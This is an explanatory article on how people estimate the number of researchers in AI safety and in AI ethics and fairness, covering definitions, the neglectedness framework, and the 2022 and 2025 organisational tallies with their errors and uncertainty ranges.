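# Counting researchers in AI safety and in AI ethics and fairness

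## The two research communities and why people count them

AI safety and AI ethics are two research communities that study how artificial intelligence can do harm. Safety researchers, as most headcounts define them, work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, such as people losing control of a highly capable system or someone using one to commit mass killing. Ethics and fairness researchers study harms that AI causes to particular people and groups, such as when a lender's software turns down applicants of one race more often than another, or when nobody takes responsibility for a decision a machine made. Since the 2010s, several people have tried to count the safety researchers. Writers often compare the results with the size of the ethics community, although nobody appears to have published a comparable count of full-time ethics researchers.

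### What each community studies, and where

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used titles and abstracts to sort 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers by the risks they address. Bias in automated decision-making was the most frequent concern in the ethics papers. The safety papers most often dealt with misspecification, where developers choose a wrong design, objective or test. Many also dealt with how hard it is to know why a system behaves as it does.

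The two communities' subjects overlap. Both work on interpretability, for example, but ethics researchers tend to ask whether a rejected applicant gets an explanation she can act on, while safety researchers try to trace the computation inside the model. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define AI safety more broadly than most headcounts do. They include robustness problems such as noisy data, so a headcount based on the papers they classify as safety would include many people who don't think about catastrophic risk.

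The AI ethics community came out of older studies of technology and society, and grew once deployed systems began causing visible, documented harm. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Both fields began to take formal shape in the mid-2010s.

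The two main conferences for ethics researchers are the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), both of which date from 2018. Safety researchers have no peer-reviewed conference of their own. They publish at general machine-learning conferences and their workshops, in company reports and preprints, and on technical discussion websites such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

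Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, but the totals are close only by an accident of how the papers were collected, and they don't show that the two communities are the same size. For ethics, they took the complete proceedings of the two conferences. For safety, they started with 383 papers from an earlier review and added 1,397 from a hand-picked list of laboratories and individuals, leaving out blog posts.

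Workplaces also differ, though the evidence is thinner. Wiblin (2017) profiled the safety field for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence*. At that time, safety researchers mostly worked in universities and at technology companies such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with others at a few small institutes such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. The field has since added the company Anthropic, non-profits such as Redwood Research, and a government body, the UK AI Security Institute. Ethics researchers work in university departments of computer science, law, philosophy and social science, and in companies and civil-society groups. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and found that 70.9% worked in academia, but they pooled the two communities and recruited mainly through one conference, so their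 figure doesn't show the split for either one.

### Headcount and full-time equivalents

A headcount is the number of people in a group, regardless of how much of their time they spend on the work. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is the working time of one full-time person, so two people working half-time make one FTE.

Suppose a university group has five members. Two work on safety full-time, two spend half their week on it, and one spends one day in five. The headcount is 5, the full-time equivalent (FTE) is 2 + 1 + 0.2 = 3.2, and the number of full-time safety researchers is 2. Any of these could honestly be reported as the number of people in the group who work on safety.

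*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, 37 of them known to be full-time. If the other 57 spent a fifth of their time on this work, the group amounted to about 48 full-time equivalents; if they spent half, about 66. The actual share was unknown, and using the higher assumption instead of the lower one raises the total by more than a third.

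### The neglectedness argument

Most of the early counts came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money or labour does the most good. They wanted the number for a specific calculation. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks the good that one more worker does into factors that multiply together:

good done per extra worker = (good done per % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per % more resources) × (% more resources per extra worker)

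The factors are scale, solvability and neglectedness, in that order, and the headcount is used to assess neglectedness. One more person increases a workforce of 100 by 1% and a workforce of 10,000 by 0.01%. This reasoning rests on an assumption of diminishing returns, in which people take the best opportunities first and later arrivals find less to do. 80,000 Hours favours a logarithmic version of this assumption, and its *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives the rule of thumb that a problem with ten times the resources is roughly ten times harder to make progress on.

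80,000 Hours turns this into a score. A problem with one full-time worker gets 12 points, ten workers 10, a hundred 8, a thousand 6, and so on down to 0 at a million. For N workers, this amounts to 12 − 2 log₁₀ N. Having 200 safety researchers rather than 150 lowers the score by only a quarter of a point, which partly explains why people accepted round numbers for so long.

The argument has weaknesses. 80,000 Hours, one of its proponents, acknowledges in a note to its career guide that returns can increase while an issue is still extremely small, with fewer than 100 people working on it. That was the size it gave for AI safety in 2017. Critics within effective altruism add that the argument applies poorly to problems where partial progress does little good until someone completes the work.

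A bigger disagreement concerns whose work to count. The framework scores only direct effort, by people who are consciously working on the problem, and leaves the useful by-products of other work to the solvability factor. The author of *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* thought this made safety look emptier than it was. The post starts from 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and estimates the share of their work that bears on long-term safety:

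relevant share = (C × O × L) + (S × L)

Here C is the share of AI work that makes systems more capable, O is the part of that work that overlaps with short-term safety, S is the share of AI work that is short-term safety work outright, and L is the part of short-term safety work that carries over to the long-term problem. With the invented values C = 80%, O = 10%, S = 5% and L = 20%, the relevant share is 2.6%, or 2,340 of 90,000 academics. The author then discounted such work by 80% because nobody had aimed it at the long-term problem. That leaves the equivalent of 468 dedicated researchers, far more than the 37 full-time people on the Alignment Forum. But the result is proportional to L, so lowering L to 2% would reduce the 468 to 47.

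The replies depended on much the same quantity. One commenter thought alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend, needed focused attention, and estimated that dedicated safety groups did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. Another pointed out that nobody treats the thousands of academics who study animals as evidence that animal welfare is well staffed. That comparison seems right, within limits, and it supports counting direct effort, provided that anyone who quotes the total says this is what it counts.

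People still use these figures to judge how neglected a problem is. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people researching AI alignment and control at about 1,000. It cites a 2025 tally by Stephen McAleese of roughly 600 technical and 500 non-technical researchers, though strictly only the 600 count as alignment and control researchers. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, also written for 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2026) says the 1,100 total may be an undercount because it covers only organisations that brand themselves as working on AI safety. She prefers "a few thousand" for everyone focused on the most important risks, and compares that with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of a single environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy.

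### The quarrel over present harms

To judge neglectedness, people compare the effort going into safety with the effort going into building AI, or into other causes such as climate change. The comparison with ethics comes from a separate argument about whether concern with future catastrophe draws people and money away from present harms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a continuing struggle between the two communities over scarce public attention and funding. Part of the hostility concerns who the safety researchers are. Bo and colleagues cite scholars who hold that the safety field's ties to effective altruism and to longtermism (the view that helping future generations is a key moral priority) made it ideologically uniform and shut out other voices.

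Qureshi replies that present dangers are real and many people should work on them, but that work on longer-term risks still needs to grow. She adds that the trade-off is often small, because methods for finding out why a model acts as it does could help against both discrimination and loss of control.

Headcounts do little to settle the dispute over displacement, because they don't show what researchers would otherwise have done. According to 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda, who now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had expected to go into finance or take a master's degree. If most safety researchers came by similar routes, few of them left ethics for safety. But one success story, chosen by the organisation that advised him, can't establish that most did. Money or press attention could also shift between the fields without any researcher moving.

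### The early numbers

80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) called work on the risks of superintelligent machines "mostly neglected", citing total research funding of well under $10 million a year. A year later Wiblin put spending at $9 million and added a count of people working directly on the problem, which was fewer than 100 worldwide across technical and strategy research. Wiblin listed think tanks such as the Brookings Institution separately, describing them as mainly studying nearer-term questions like driverless cars and employment.

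In 2020, Vox reported that about 50 people worked full-time on technical AI safety. A presentation the next year put the number of full-time technical alignment researchers at fewer than 100. In 2022, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued on Twitter that there were about ten groups of about ten researchers, or 100 in total. A LessWrong post that year estimated 150, and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated 100 to 200. In August, Hilton estimated 300 in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, using AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field.

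| Year | Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Wiblin | fewer than 100 | people working directly on the problem, technical and strategy |
| 2020 | Vox | about 50 | full-time technical researchers |
| 2021 | Presentation | fewer than 100 | full-time technical alignment researchers |
| 2022 | Todd | about 100 | researchers in about ten safety groups |
| 2022 | LessWrong post | about 150 | full-time technical researchers |
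| 2022 | Effective Altruism Forum post | 100 to 200 | full-time technical researchers |
| 2022 | Hilton | about 300 (90% confidence interval 100 to 1,500) | people working directly on existential risk from AI, about two-thirds of them technical |

As far as anyone can tell, the field did not halve between 2017 and 2020 or grow sixfold in the next two years, although the figures in the table fall and rise by those amounts. Wiblin gave a ceiling for all direct work and Vox a point estimate for the technical part, so both could be right even if the field hadn't changed. Todd's figure is the only one in the table that came with an earlier number from the same person, about 30 in 2017, which would mean the field slightly more than tripled in five years. But Todd later wrote that the thread was off the top of his head and missed the latest year of growth, and he went on to use 300 for technical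 researchers alone. Hilton's 300, from the same year, included everyone, which leaves about 200 technical researchers.

Hilton was unusually open about the uncertainty in the estimate of 300 people working on AI safety. The 90% confidence interval, a range Hilton thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value, runs from 100 to 1,500 people, which corresponds to neglectedness scores from 8 down to about 5.6. AI Watch might lack some organisations, count some people twice, or include people who had left. Two years earlier its raw list had held 778 names, many of them inactive or working on other existential risks, so the total depended a good deal on how the list was filtered. Asked why the total was so low, Hilton explained that it left out people still training for the field, staff of 80,000 Hours itself, and anyone working on AI ethics more broadly. The estimate therefore covers AI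 safety in Hilton's sense, not all work on harm from AI.

### The steps of a count

A fresh count goes in roughly this order.

1. Write down who counts as a safety researcher and who as an ethics researcher, including the awkward cases such as doctoral students and operations staff.
2. List the safety organisations, estimate the FTEs at each and add them up.
3. Add the people no organisation's staff page shows, such as independent researchers, and strike out anyone already in the total.
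4. Estimate the safety and ethics staff inside AI companies, often from indirect signs such as the authors of a company's safety papers.
5. Estimate the ethics community from what records there are, chiefly those of its conferences, without treating an author or an attendee as an FTE.
6. Measure growth by applying one inclusion rule at two dates, and check whether a rise comes from new researchers or from a longer list.

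## Deciding who counts as a safety or an ethics researcher

Suppose a computer scientist at a university spends two days a week studying how attackers trick language models into ignoring their safeguards. Her papers never mention catastrophe, and three doctoral students work with her on this. An estimator could defensibly count her group as 0, 0.4, 1 or 4 safety researchers. The count is 0 if only people worried about catastrophic risk qualify, 0.4 if the estimator measures her working time and leaves out students, 1 if anyone who does some of the work counts in full but students are still left out, and 4 if students count as well. Every published total depends on choices like these, whether or not the estimator wrote them down.

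### Motive or content

An estimator can count only people who work in order to prevent a catastrophe, or anyone whose work would help prevent one, whatever their motive. Counting by motive usually gives a smaller total, and it suits the neglectedness calculation better because that calculation measures direct effort. But motives are hard to see from outside. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, point out that two papers could report similar experiments while only one presents the results as bearing on future systems. The researchers who make that connection explicit will mostly be those who already think of safety as a matter of future catastrophe, so a count by motive can end up depending on how people write their introductions.

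*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* classifies research by its content. It counts anything that helps people control artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most intellectual work), including parts of algorithmic fairness. On this basis, it estimates that universities have the equivalent of 468 dedicated researchers. Counting by content includes useful work that counting by researchers' motives would miss, but it requires guessing how much of each field is relevant.

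The two rules give different counts for the Stanford Center for AI Safety. The 2020 post cites it as a centre that worked on many of the relevant topics but did not mention general intelligence or alignment. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) nevertheless counts 20 technical FTEs there. If the 2020 description still holds, a strict motive rule would remove all 20, or about 3% of McAleese's technical total.

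A rule based on stated motive can also be too broad. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers for *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), and one of their conditions was that a paper's stated motivation include a clear need for safe AI algorithms. The largest group of papers that met the conditions dealt with noisy data and outliers, which few people would call a catastrophic risk.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini would treat all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI as safety research, however small the harm. They argue that the usual division separates harms that have the same cause. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text. An estimator who adopted their definition would count much of the ethics community as safety researchers, leaving little reason to compare the two groups.

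Some ethics research would stay outside even then. Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave out much of the work on power and legitimacy, such as who may rightly use AI to make decisions about others. They also leave out work that mainly seeks justice for people AI has already harmed, and some work on helping rejected applicants understand and challenge decisions. So an estimator can't define ethics researchers as people who study the smaller harms. The ethics side needs its own rule, and the estimator has to decide how to count people who meet both the safety and the ethics rule. To avoid counting them twice, an estimate of working time can split their hours between the two columns, while a headcount needs a separate column for them.

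### Working time

Counting only full-time researchers is simpler than estimating full-time equivalents (FTEs), and it excludes people who have written one relevant paper. It also excludes everyone who divides their time. McAleese gives the example of someone who calls herself a language-model researcher, spends part of her week running models on ordinary benchmarks and the rest on new alignment methods, and is not in the 2025 tally. Counting everyone who does any of the work would include her as one full researcher. An FTE count would include only her hours on alignment, but the estimator rarely knows anyone's hours.

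In official statistics, only hours spent on research count towards a research FTE, according to UNESCO's *Goal 9*, a guide to one set of United Nations development indicators. The rule matters most in universities, where a professor who teaches for half her working hours can't be more than half a research FTE. If an estimator applied this rule to ethics professors but counted every head of a safety group as one full-time researcher, the ethics community would look smaller than it is.

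### Researchers, engineers, advocates and support staff

Official statisticians sort research staff by job. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the international guide to measuring research and development, distinguishes researchers from technicians and other supporting staff, and Eurostat (2026), the European Union's statistical office, follows it. Managers, administrators and clerical staff count as research personnel if they directly serve the research, while canteen, maintenance and security workers don't. Eurostat also publishes a separate figure for researchers, so readers can choose which count to use.

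AI safety estimators have drawn the line in roughly the same place. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, counted engineers and other staff who seemed to work directly on safety, but not engineers who build general AI systems that safety researchers might later use. Hilton estimated that there were about 400 direct workers and about 800 people in complementary roles, mostly support staff. Including the second group would triple the total, but the 90% confidence interval for that group ran from 2 to 2,357, so the size of the increase is close to unknown.

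Support staff could be included because research organisations can't run without them, and money spent on them also goes towards the problem. But the total would then no longer measure research, since hiring an accountant would raise it.

Advocates are similarly hard to classify. Someone who lobbies for a law on dangerous AI is working on the problem, so a neglectedness estimate should probably include her, even though she isn't a researcher. An estimator who includes her should also include civil-society campaigners against biased software on the ethics side. Of the 489 FTEs on McAleese's 2025 non-technical list, 79 (16%) are at nine organisations in the "advocacy" category. The campaign group Pause AI has 20. The largest single entry is the European AI Office, a regulator, with 50.

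Only 161 of the 489 are in McAleese's "research" category. The actual number of researchers is higher, since the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation with 40 FTEs, is listed under "governance". Still, people who quote the total tend to call all 489 researchers, which uses the word quite loosely.

### Students and trainees

Doctoral students do much of the research in a university group, so leaving them out would make academic work look smaller than it is. The OECD discusses doctoral and master's students separately because some of them do research and others are mainly learning. McAleese's technical list has about 130 FTEs in university groups, roughly a fifth of the total. Excluding every student could remove a large part of that from the safety count, and might reduce the ethics count proportionally more if that community has many academics.

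Including people who are still preparing to enter the field can greatly inflate a count. In 2020, an 80,000 Hours discussion group on AI safety had 400 members, almost all of them junior, when only 37 people on the Alignment Forum were known to be working full-time. Including the group's members would have made the total more than ten times as large. The number of aspiring researchers can also grow much faster than the number of jobs. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years.

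Eurostat keeps two categories. Research personnel are people whose occupation is research. Human resources in science and technology also include people who only have the education for such work, and that number is much higher. Measuring how much safety research is happening now requires an equivalent of the narrower category. Forecasting how many researchers there could be in five years would require something like the wider one.

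### Self-description or employer

Most estimators count researchers by employer because staff pages are easy to check. This method wrongly includes some people and misses others. Commenting on McAleese's tally, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety group at Berkeley, said that some employees of safety organisations work on other things. The researcher expected a larger error from leaving out people who work elsewhere, especially academics who work almost entirely on safety but don't call it that. The researcher suggested describing the total as "the number of people working at AI safety organizations" and asked McAleese to publish the guidelines for inclusion. Some American "responsible AI" initiatives might also belong on the list, the researcher added, depending on the definition.

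Asking researchers what they call themselves would find some of the missing people, but labels go in and out of fashion. Transformer reports that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as a fringe subject. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to the way people feel about a religious recruiter, and now describes safety as an extremely popular topic. A researcher who once avoided the label may now adopt it without changing her work, which would add one safety researcher to a count based on labels.

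Self-chosen labels can also be too broad. McAleese found more than 300 people on Google Scholar who tag themselves with "AI governance", but that tag could equally describe someone who studies rules for hiring software or someone who studies treaties on superintelligence. A survey that asked about both the label and the work would at least show how often the two don't match.

### Two published rules

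Hilton and McAleese both set out to count work on existential risk, and both reported about 400 FTEs. Their rules differ in the details.

| | Hilton, January 2023 | McAleese, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Potentially existential risks from AI | Existential risk from advanced AI |
| Stated exclusions | AI ethics and wider safety work that helps only indirectly | Short-term problems such as AI bias and self-driving car safety |
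| Unit | FTE | FTE |
| People in training | Excluded | Some students and training-programme participants included |
| Support staff | Separate estimate | No separate estimate |

Hilton strictly excluded indirect work. Hilton thought that much AI ethics and wider safety research was relevant to existential risk, but excluded it because it aimed at other risks. The count also left out people trying to prevent wars between great powers or to improve how institutions make decisions, although success in either could make an AI catastrophe less likely. Without some such cut-off, a count of work on AI risk would include much of international relations.

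The agreement on 400 is weaker confirmation than it seems, since Hilton used McAleese's figures as one of three inputs. Hilton's 90% confidence interval, 200 to 1,000, reflects both missing data and what Hilton described as doubt about whether these were the right judgement calls, given the range of plausible definitions. Better staff lists would therefore reduce only part of that uncertainty.

By 2025 McAleese was using a looser rule. Asked about missing organisations, McAleese said the new tally covered those that focused on safety from general AI or contributed significantly to it, including through governance and advocacy. "Contributed significantly" is a broad criterion, and several organisations on the non-technical list would also belong in a count of the ethics community.

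### Moving three organisations

The count can depend a lot on where the boundary is drawn, because many people would class three entries on that list as ethics organisations. The AI Now Institute (15 FTEs) studies the social consequences of AI and the power of the companies that build it. The Ada Lovelace Institute (15), a British research body, studies how data and AI affect people and society. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (25), in Cambridge, works on subjects from the ethics of AI to the nature of intelligence.

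Reclassifying them moves 55 FTEs (15 + 15 + 25) from safety to ethics without anyone changing jobs. The safety count falls by about 11%, from 489 to 434, and the difference between the two counts changes by 110.

A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre told McAleese that 25 was too high a figure for the centre. The centre covers a very broad range of governance, ethics and humanities topics, and perhaps a quarter of its work was specifically relevant to governing transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society on a very large scale). The researcher expected the same problem at other broad groups, such as Ada Lovelace. McAleese replied that the entries were guesses at the fraction of each organisation's staff who focus on safety, that some might be too high, and that the Leverhulme figure could come down, but the published table still lists 25.

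Splitting an organisation's researchers between safety and ethics is more accurate than moving them all from one category to the other, if someone who works there can supply the fraction. The table below first applies the suggested quarter to all three organisations, as a guess, and then to Leverhulme alone.

| Treatment | FTEs left on the safety list | FTEs moved to ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Leave all three in place | 489 | 0 |
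| Keep a quarter of each | about 448 | about 41 |
| Keep a quarter of Leverhulme, move the other two | about 440 | about 49 |
| Move all three | 434 | 55 |

The largest of these changes moves the neglectedness score on 80,000 Hours' scale by only a tenth of a point. It matters more to someone comparing the two communities, or comparing one year with another. McAleese's 2022 count included 4 FTEs at Leverhulme and left out AI Now and Ada Lovelace, although both already existed. These three organisations account for 51 of the non-technical FTEs added between the two counts, and most of those 51 are probably due to a change in the counting rule.

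### Krueger's objection

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has objected to counting the people who work "directly" on existential risk. He argues that such counts foster an us-versus-them mindset and discount other researchers' contributions. McAleese's 2025 tally credits Krueger's own group with 15 FTEs, so he isn't objecting as someone who was left out.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that a field's boundaries influence who collaborates with whom, what researchers read and whom governments treat as experts. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that defining safety by existential risk may exclude researchers who are committed to making AI safe but approach it differently. Such a definition could also lead people who doubt the existential predictions to resist safety measures.

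Transformer describes some of the insularity Krueger has in mind. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at conventional machine-learning venues, a common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Researchers in natural language processing have complained that newcomers to interpretability ignore the mainstream literature and reinvent its methods.

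None of this is evidence that headcounts cause the insularity. Transformer's account gives more obvious causes, including a small circle of funders and the concentration of researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. A count might reinforce the habit of treating everyone else's work as worthless, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Any such estimate needs a cutoff. If Hilton had tried to count everyone whose work bears on existential risk, the total would have depended on guesses about how much of AI ethics, ordinary software safety and diplomacy is relevant. Krueger's objection applies more strongly to how people use the number than to the estimate itself. Hilton excluded ethics research despite thinking some of it relevant, so anyone who quotes the figure of 400 as the number of people whose work helps has misread it.

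An estimator can answer much of the objection by labelling the total with the counting rule, for instance "FTEs working directly on existential risk from AI", and listing the disputed cases next to it. For McAleese's non-technical list, that would mean reporting 434 FTEs, plus 55 at three organisations that could be either included or excluded.

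## Counting safety researchers organisation by organisation

Most safety totals are organisational tallies, which add up the estimated FTEs at each organisation that does safety work. McAleese has made two, in 2022 and 2025, and published the whole table both times. Readers used these tables to dispute individual entries.

Written out, the calculation is:

total = sum over organisations of (staff × share of their time spent on safety) + people at no listed organisation − people counted twice

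An estimator can look up only the number of staff, and even that only roughly. The rest is judgement.

### Finding the organisations

McAleese's 2022 list had 21 technical organisations and 12 non-technical ones. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* began with 70 and 45. McAleese found these through ordinary web searches and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds, and also had some data from Ryan Kidd of the training programme MATS. When a reader asked whether the staff numbers also came from Gemini, McAleese replied that the tool only suggested organisations, and that the estimates came from visiting their websites. Those visits would catch any organisation Gemini had invented, but not the ones the searches missed, and a search for "AI safety" will mostly find organisations that use the phrase.

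An estimator can also start from the research and identify the people doing it. For *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the reviewers went through preprints on alignment, all the posts on the Alignment Forum and a year's worth of Twitter, then sorted what they found by research agenda, spending about two hours on each entry. This method is good for finding groups missing from a list of organisations. The previous year's edition also estimated the number of FTEs for each agenda, but adding up those figures risks double counting, since a researcher who works on two agendas may appear under both.

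### From a staff page to a number

In 2022 McAleese ranked the evidence from most to least reliable: an organisation's own page of researchers, people who worked there, the author lists on its publications, and LinkedIn's employee figures.

An organisation's safety researchers can be hard to count even when it lists its people by role. In 2022 Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) listed 8 researchers, 21 graduate students and 11 interns, 40 people in all. McAleese was willing to count students and interns, but doubted that all 40 worked there full-time and suspected that some were already in the total as Alignment Forum authors. McAleese's estimate for CHAI was 25, with a range of 5 to 50. In 2025 McAleese put CHAI at 10. A CHAI researcher, commenting on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, called that a major undercount and estimated 18 technical FTEs.

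A single message to an insider can narrow an estimate considerably. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024) listed Alex Altair's small theoretical project at 1 to 10 FTEs. Altair replied that it averaged 2 over the year. McAleese's 2025 table lists the same project, by then called Dovetail Research, at 5. The project may have grown, or the 5 may be a guess.

People who merely know the field are less helpful, because they contradict one another. McAleese first estimated that Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, had 10 non-technical FTEs. One reader had heard it was about 3, another said at least 5, and McAleese settled on 4. A reader had also heard from a good source that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, had well under 10 researchers focused on safety. McAleese kept the entry at 10, partly because CSET had put out more than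 20 publications that year, about half of them related to AI governance. That seems a weak reason, because a paper on AI governance needn't concern existential risk, which the 2022 tally was meant to cover.

For 2025, McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn and each organisation's published work, and described the final figure as "an intuitive guess based on this information". The revised technical table is consistent with that, since 33 of its 69 entries are multiples of five, and those 33 account for about two-thirds of the FTEs. Entries such as 31 for METR and 19 for Apollo Research, which both test AI models for dangerous behaviour, look more like counts of names.

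### Independent researchers and double counting

Some researchers have no organisation, or work at one too small to be listed. McAleese first tried to include them in 2022 by counting the people who posted on the Alignment Forum as a separate group. A reader objected that most of these people already had employers in the table. For example, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote some of that year's top posts, but Christiano worked at the Alignment Research Center and Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The reader estimated that McAleese had counted four or five of the top authors twice.

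McAleese then looked up everyone who had posted in roughly the previous six months and kept only those who worked at none of the listed organisations. This left about 80 people, including independent researchers, academics, doctoral and master's students, and trainees on programmes such as MATS. McAleese put them in a row called "Other", with a range of 15 to 150.

The technical "Other" row was the largest in the table, with 80 of the 277 technical FTEs, and in some ways the least reliable. It began as a headcount, so a student who had written one post could be counted as a full-time researcher. The non-technical list had its own "Other" row, which McAleese built from Google Scholar. About 45 people there had tagged their profiles "AI governance", and about 8 of them worked at none of the listed organisations. McAleese entered 10.

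The double counting could be fixed only because forum posts come with names. Any new tally would benefit from a private list of the names behind each entry, since no one can find duplicates from the counts alone.

### The 2022 totals

Readers' strongest criticism was of the non-technical list, which totalled 93 when one reader checked it. The reader estimated about 42, or about 55 after adding Rethink Priorities, a research group, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of safety work. McAleese accepted part of the criticism, removed two Californian organisations that had accounted for 15 FTEs because they seemed to have no full-time researchers, and reduced several other entries. But McAleese also raised OpenAI and DeepMind from 5 to 10 each. With the additions, the total came to 86, only 7 lower than before, although more than half the entries had changed.

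On the technical side, McAleese lowered the estimate for MIRI from 15 to 10 after finding one leader and nine research staff on its website. McAleese also deleted the entries for Google Brain and Meta for lack of information. Deleting an entry has the same effect on the total as entering zero, so a low guess with a wide range would have been better.

| | Estimate | Published range | Range if the errors are independent |
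|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 277 | 99 to 558 | about 203 to 374 |
| Non-technical | 86 | 41 to 203 | about 70 to 128 |
| Total | 363 | 140 to 761 | about 288 to 469 |

McAleese rounded the estimates to 300 and 100, for a total of 400. Rounding up both parts added 37 people to the total, about 10%, which is more than most of the corrections did. McAleese also wrote that the right order of magnitude, to be conservative, was around 100, although 363 is closer to 1,000 on a logarithmic scale.

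### Ranges that are too wide

The published ranges come from adding up all the lower bounds and all the upper bounds. McAleese gave each row a 95% confidence interval, so there is about one chance in 40 that a given organisation has fewer people than its lower bound. If the errors at two organisations are independent, the chance that both are below their lower bounds is one in 1,600. For the true total to be as low as 99, nearly all 22 technical rows would have to be at the bottom of their ranges. Some entries will be too high and others too low, so the errors will partly cancel.

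The usual way to allow for this is to square the distance between each estimate and its bound, add the squares and take the square root:

distance for the total = √(d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …)

If two organisations each have 10 researchers, give or take 5, adding the bounds gives a range of 10 to 30. The formula gives a margin of √(25 + 25), or about 7, so the range is 13 to 27. Applied to McAleese's technical rows, with the lower and upper margins calculated separately, the formula gives the range of 203 to 374 in the table's last column. That range is less than two-fifths as wide as the published one. It is approximate because many of the upper bounds are further from the estimate than the lower bounds are, and a full simulation would probably move it up a little.

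Most of the remaining width comes from the "Other" row. If McAleese had known that there were exactly 80 people in that row, the technical range would have shrunk to about 242 to 345. Better figures for the small organisations would have made almost no difference.

The narrower range understates the uncertainty, though, because the errors aren't really independent. McAleese made all the estimates by the same methods. If McAleese counted too many graduate students as full-time, the estimates for CHAI and all the university groups are too high, and those errors don't cancel. The intervals also don't allow for organisations missing from the list. A realistic range is somewhere between the two columns, probably with more room at the upper end.

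Hilton, who reused McAleese's table a few months later, inherited the wide version. After moving a few organisations between categories, Hilton got a mean of 267 technical FTEs with a range of 110 to 552. Hilton had two other technical estimates, 196 from the AI Watch database and 580 from a method that allows for academics outside the listed groups, and merged the three by taking their geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product:

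(196 × 580 × 267)^(1/3) ≈ 312

An ordinary average would be higher, at 348, because the 580 affects it more. For governance and strategy, the geometric mean of 151, 100 and 81 is about 107. Adding this to the technical estimate gives 419, close to the 400 that Hilton reported. Combining estimates this way is reasonable when there is no strong reason to prefer one, but here the highest technical input is three times the lowest, and much of that gap probably reflects different decisions about whom to count.

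### The 2025 totals

McAleese's 2025 tally has two versions. In the original, he reported 70 technical organisations with 645 FTEs, 620 of them at organisations still active, and 45 non-technical organisations with 489 FTEs. The revised version, now on both LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, has 629 technical FTEs, 604 of them at active organisations, and 49 non-technical organisations with 500 FTEs. Both totals round to the 1,100 that people usually quote.

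McAleese didn't update the total under the revised technical table, which is still 645, or the non-technical table, which still has the old 45 rows and 489 FTEs and so doesn't show which four organisations brought the figure to 500. The rows add up to 629 (or 604 active) for technical work and 489 for non-technical work.

The rows of the original technical table add up to 649, four more than the printed total of 645. The difference hardly matters, but it suggests that someone changed an entry without updating the total.

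A larger error involved Apart Research, which runs research hackathons and fellowships and had 4 FTEs in 2022. It appeared twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. A reader asked whether one row was the core team and the other the hackathon volunteers. McAleese said the duplicate was a mistake and promised to remove it. The revised table has a single row with 30 FTEs, which matches neither original figure, and McAleese didn't explain the change.

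Three other entries are training programmes or shared premises. MATS has 20 FTEs. Constellation, a workspace in Berkeley used by several safety organisations, has 18, and LISA, a similar centre in London, has 10 together with its related programmes. McAleese doesn't say whether these are staff, trainees or tenants. If they are staff, many will be running courses and buildings rather than doing research. Tenants may already be counted under their employers. Trainees do research, so removing all 48 probably excludes too many people, but it gives the largest effect these entries could have.

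| Step | Change | Technical FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Original rows, added correctly | | 649 |
| Replace Apart's two rows with one of 30 | −20 | 629 |
| Leave out three groups that had closed | −25 | 604 |
| Leave out MATS, Constellation and LISA | −48 | 556 |
| Use the insider's 18 for CHAI instead of 10 | +8 | 564 |

MIRI, one of the three "closed" groups, still exists. McAleese treats its technical work as having ended in 2024 and lists MIRI again among the non-technical organisations, with 5 FTEs for advocacy.

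Together, these changes remove 85 FTEs, about 13% of the original sum. The reduction is negligible for an order-of-magnitude estimate but not for measuring growth, because 85 FTEs is about what the field would add in a year if it grew by 15%. Moving three non-technical organisations to the ethics column would change the total by another 55 FTEs.

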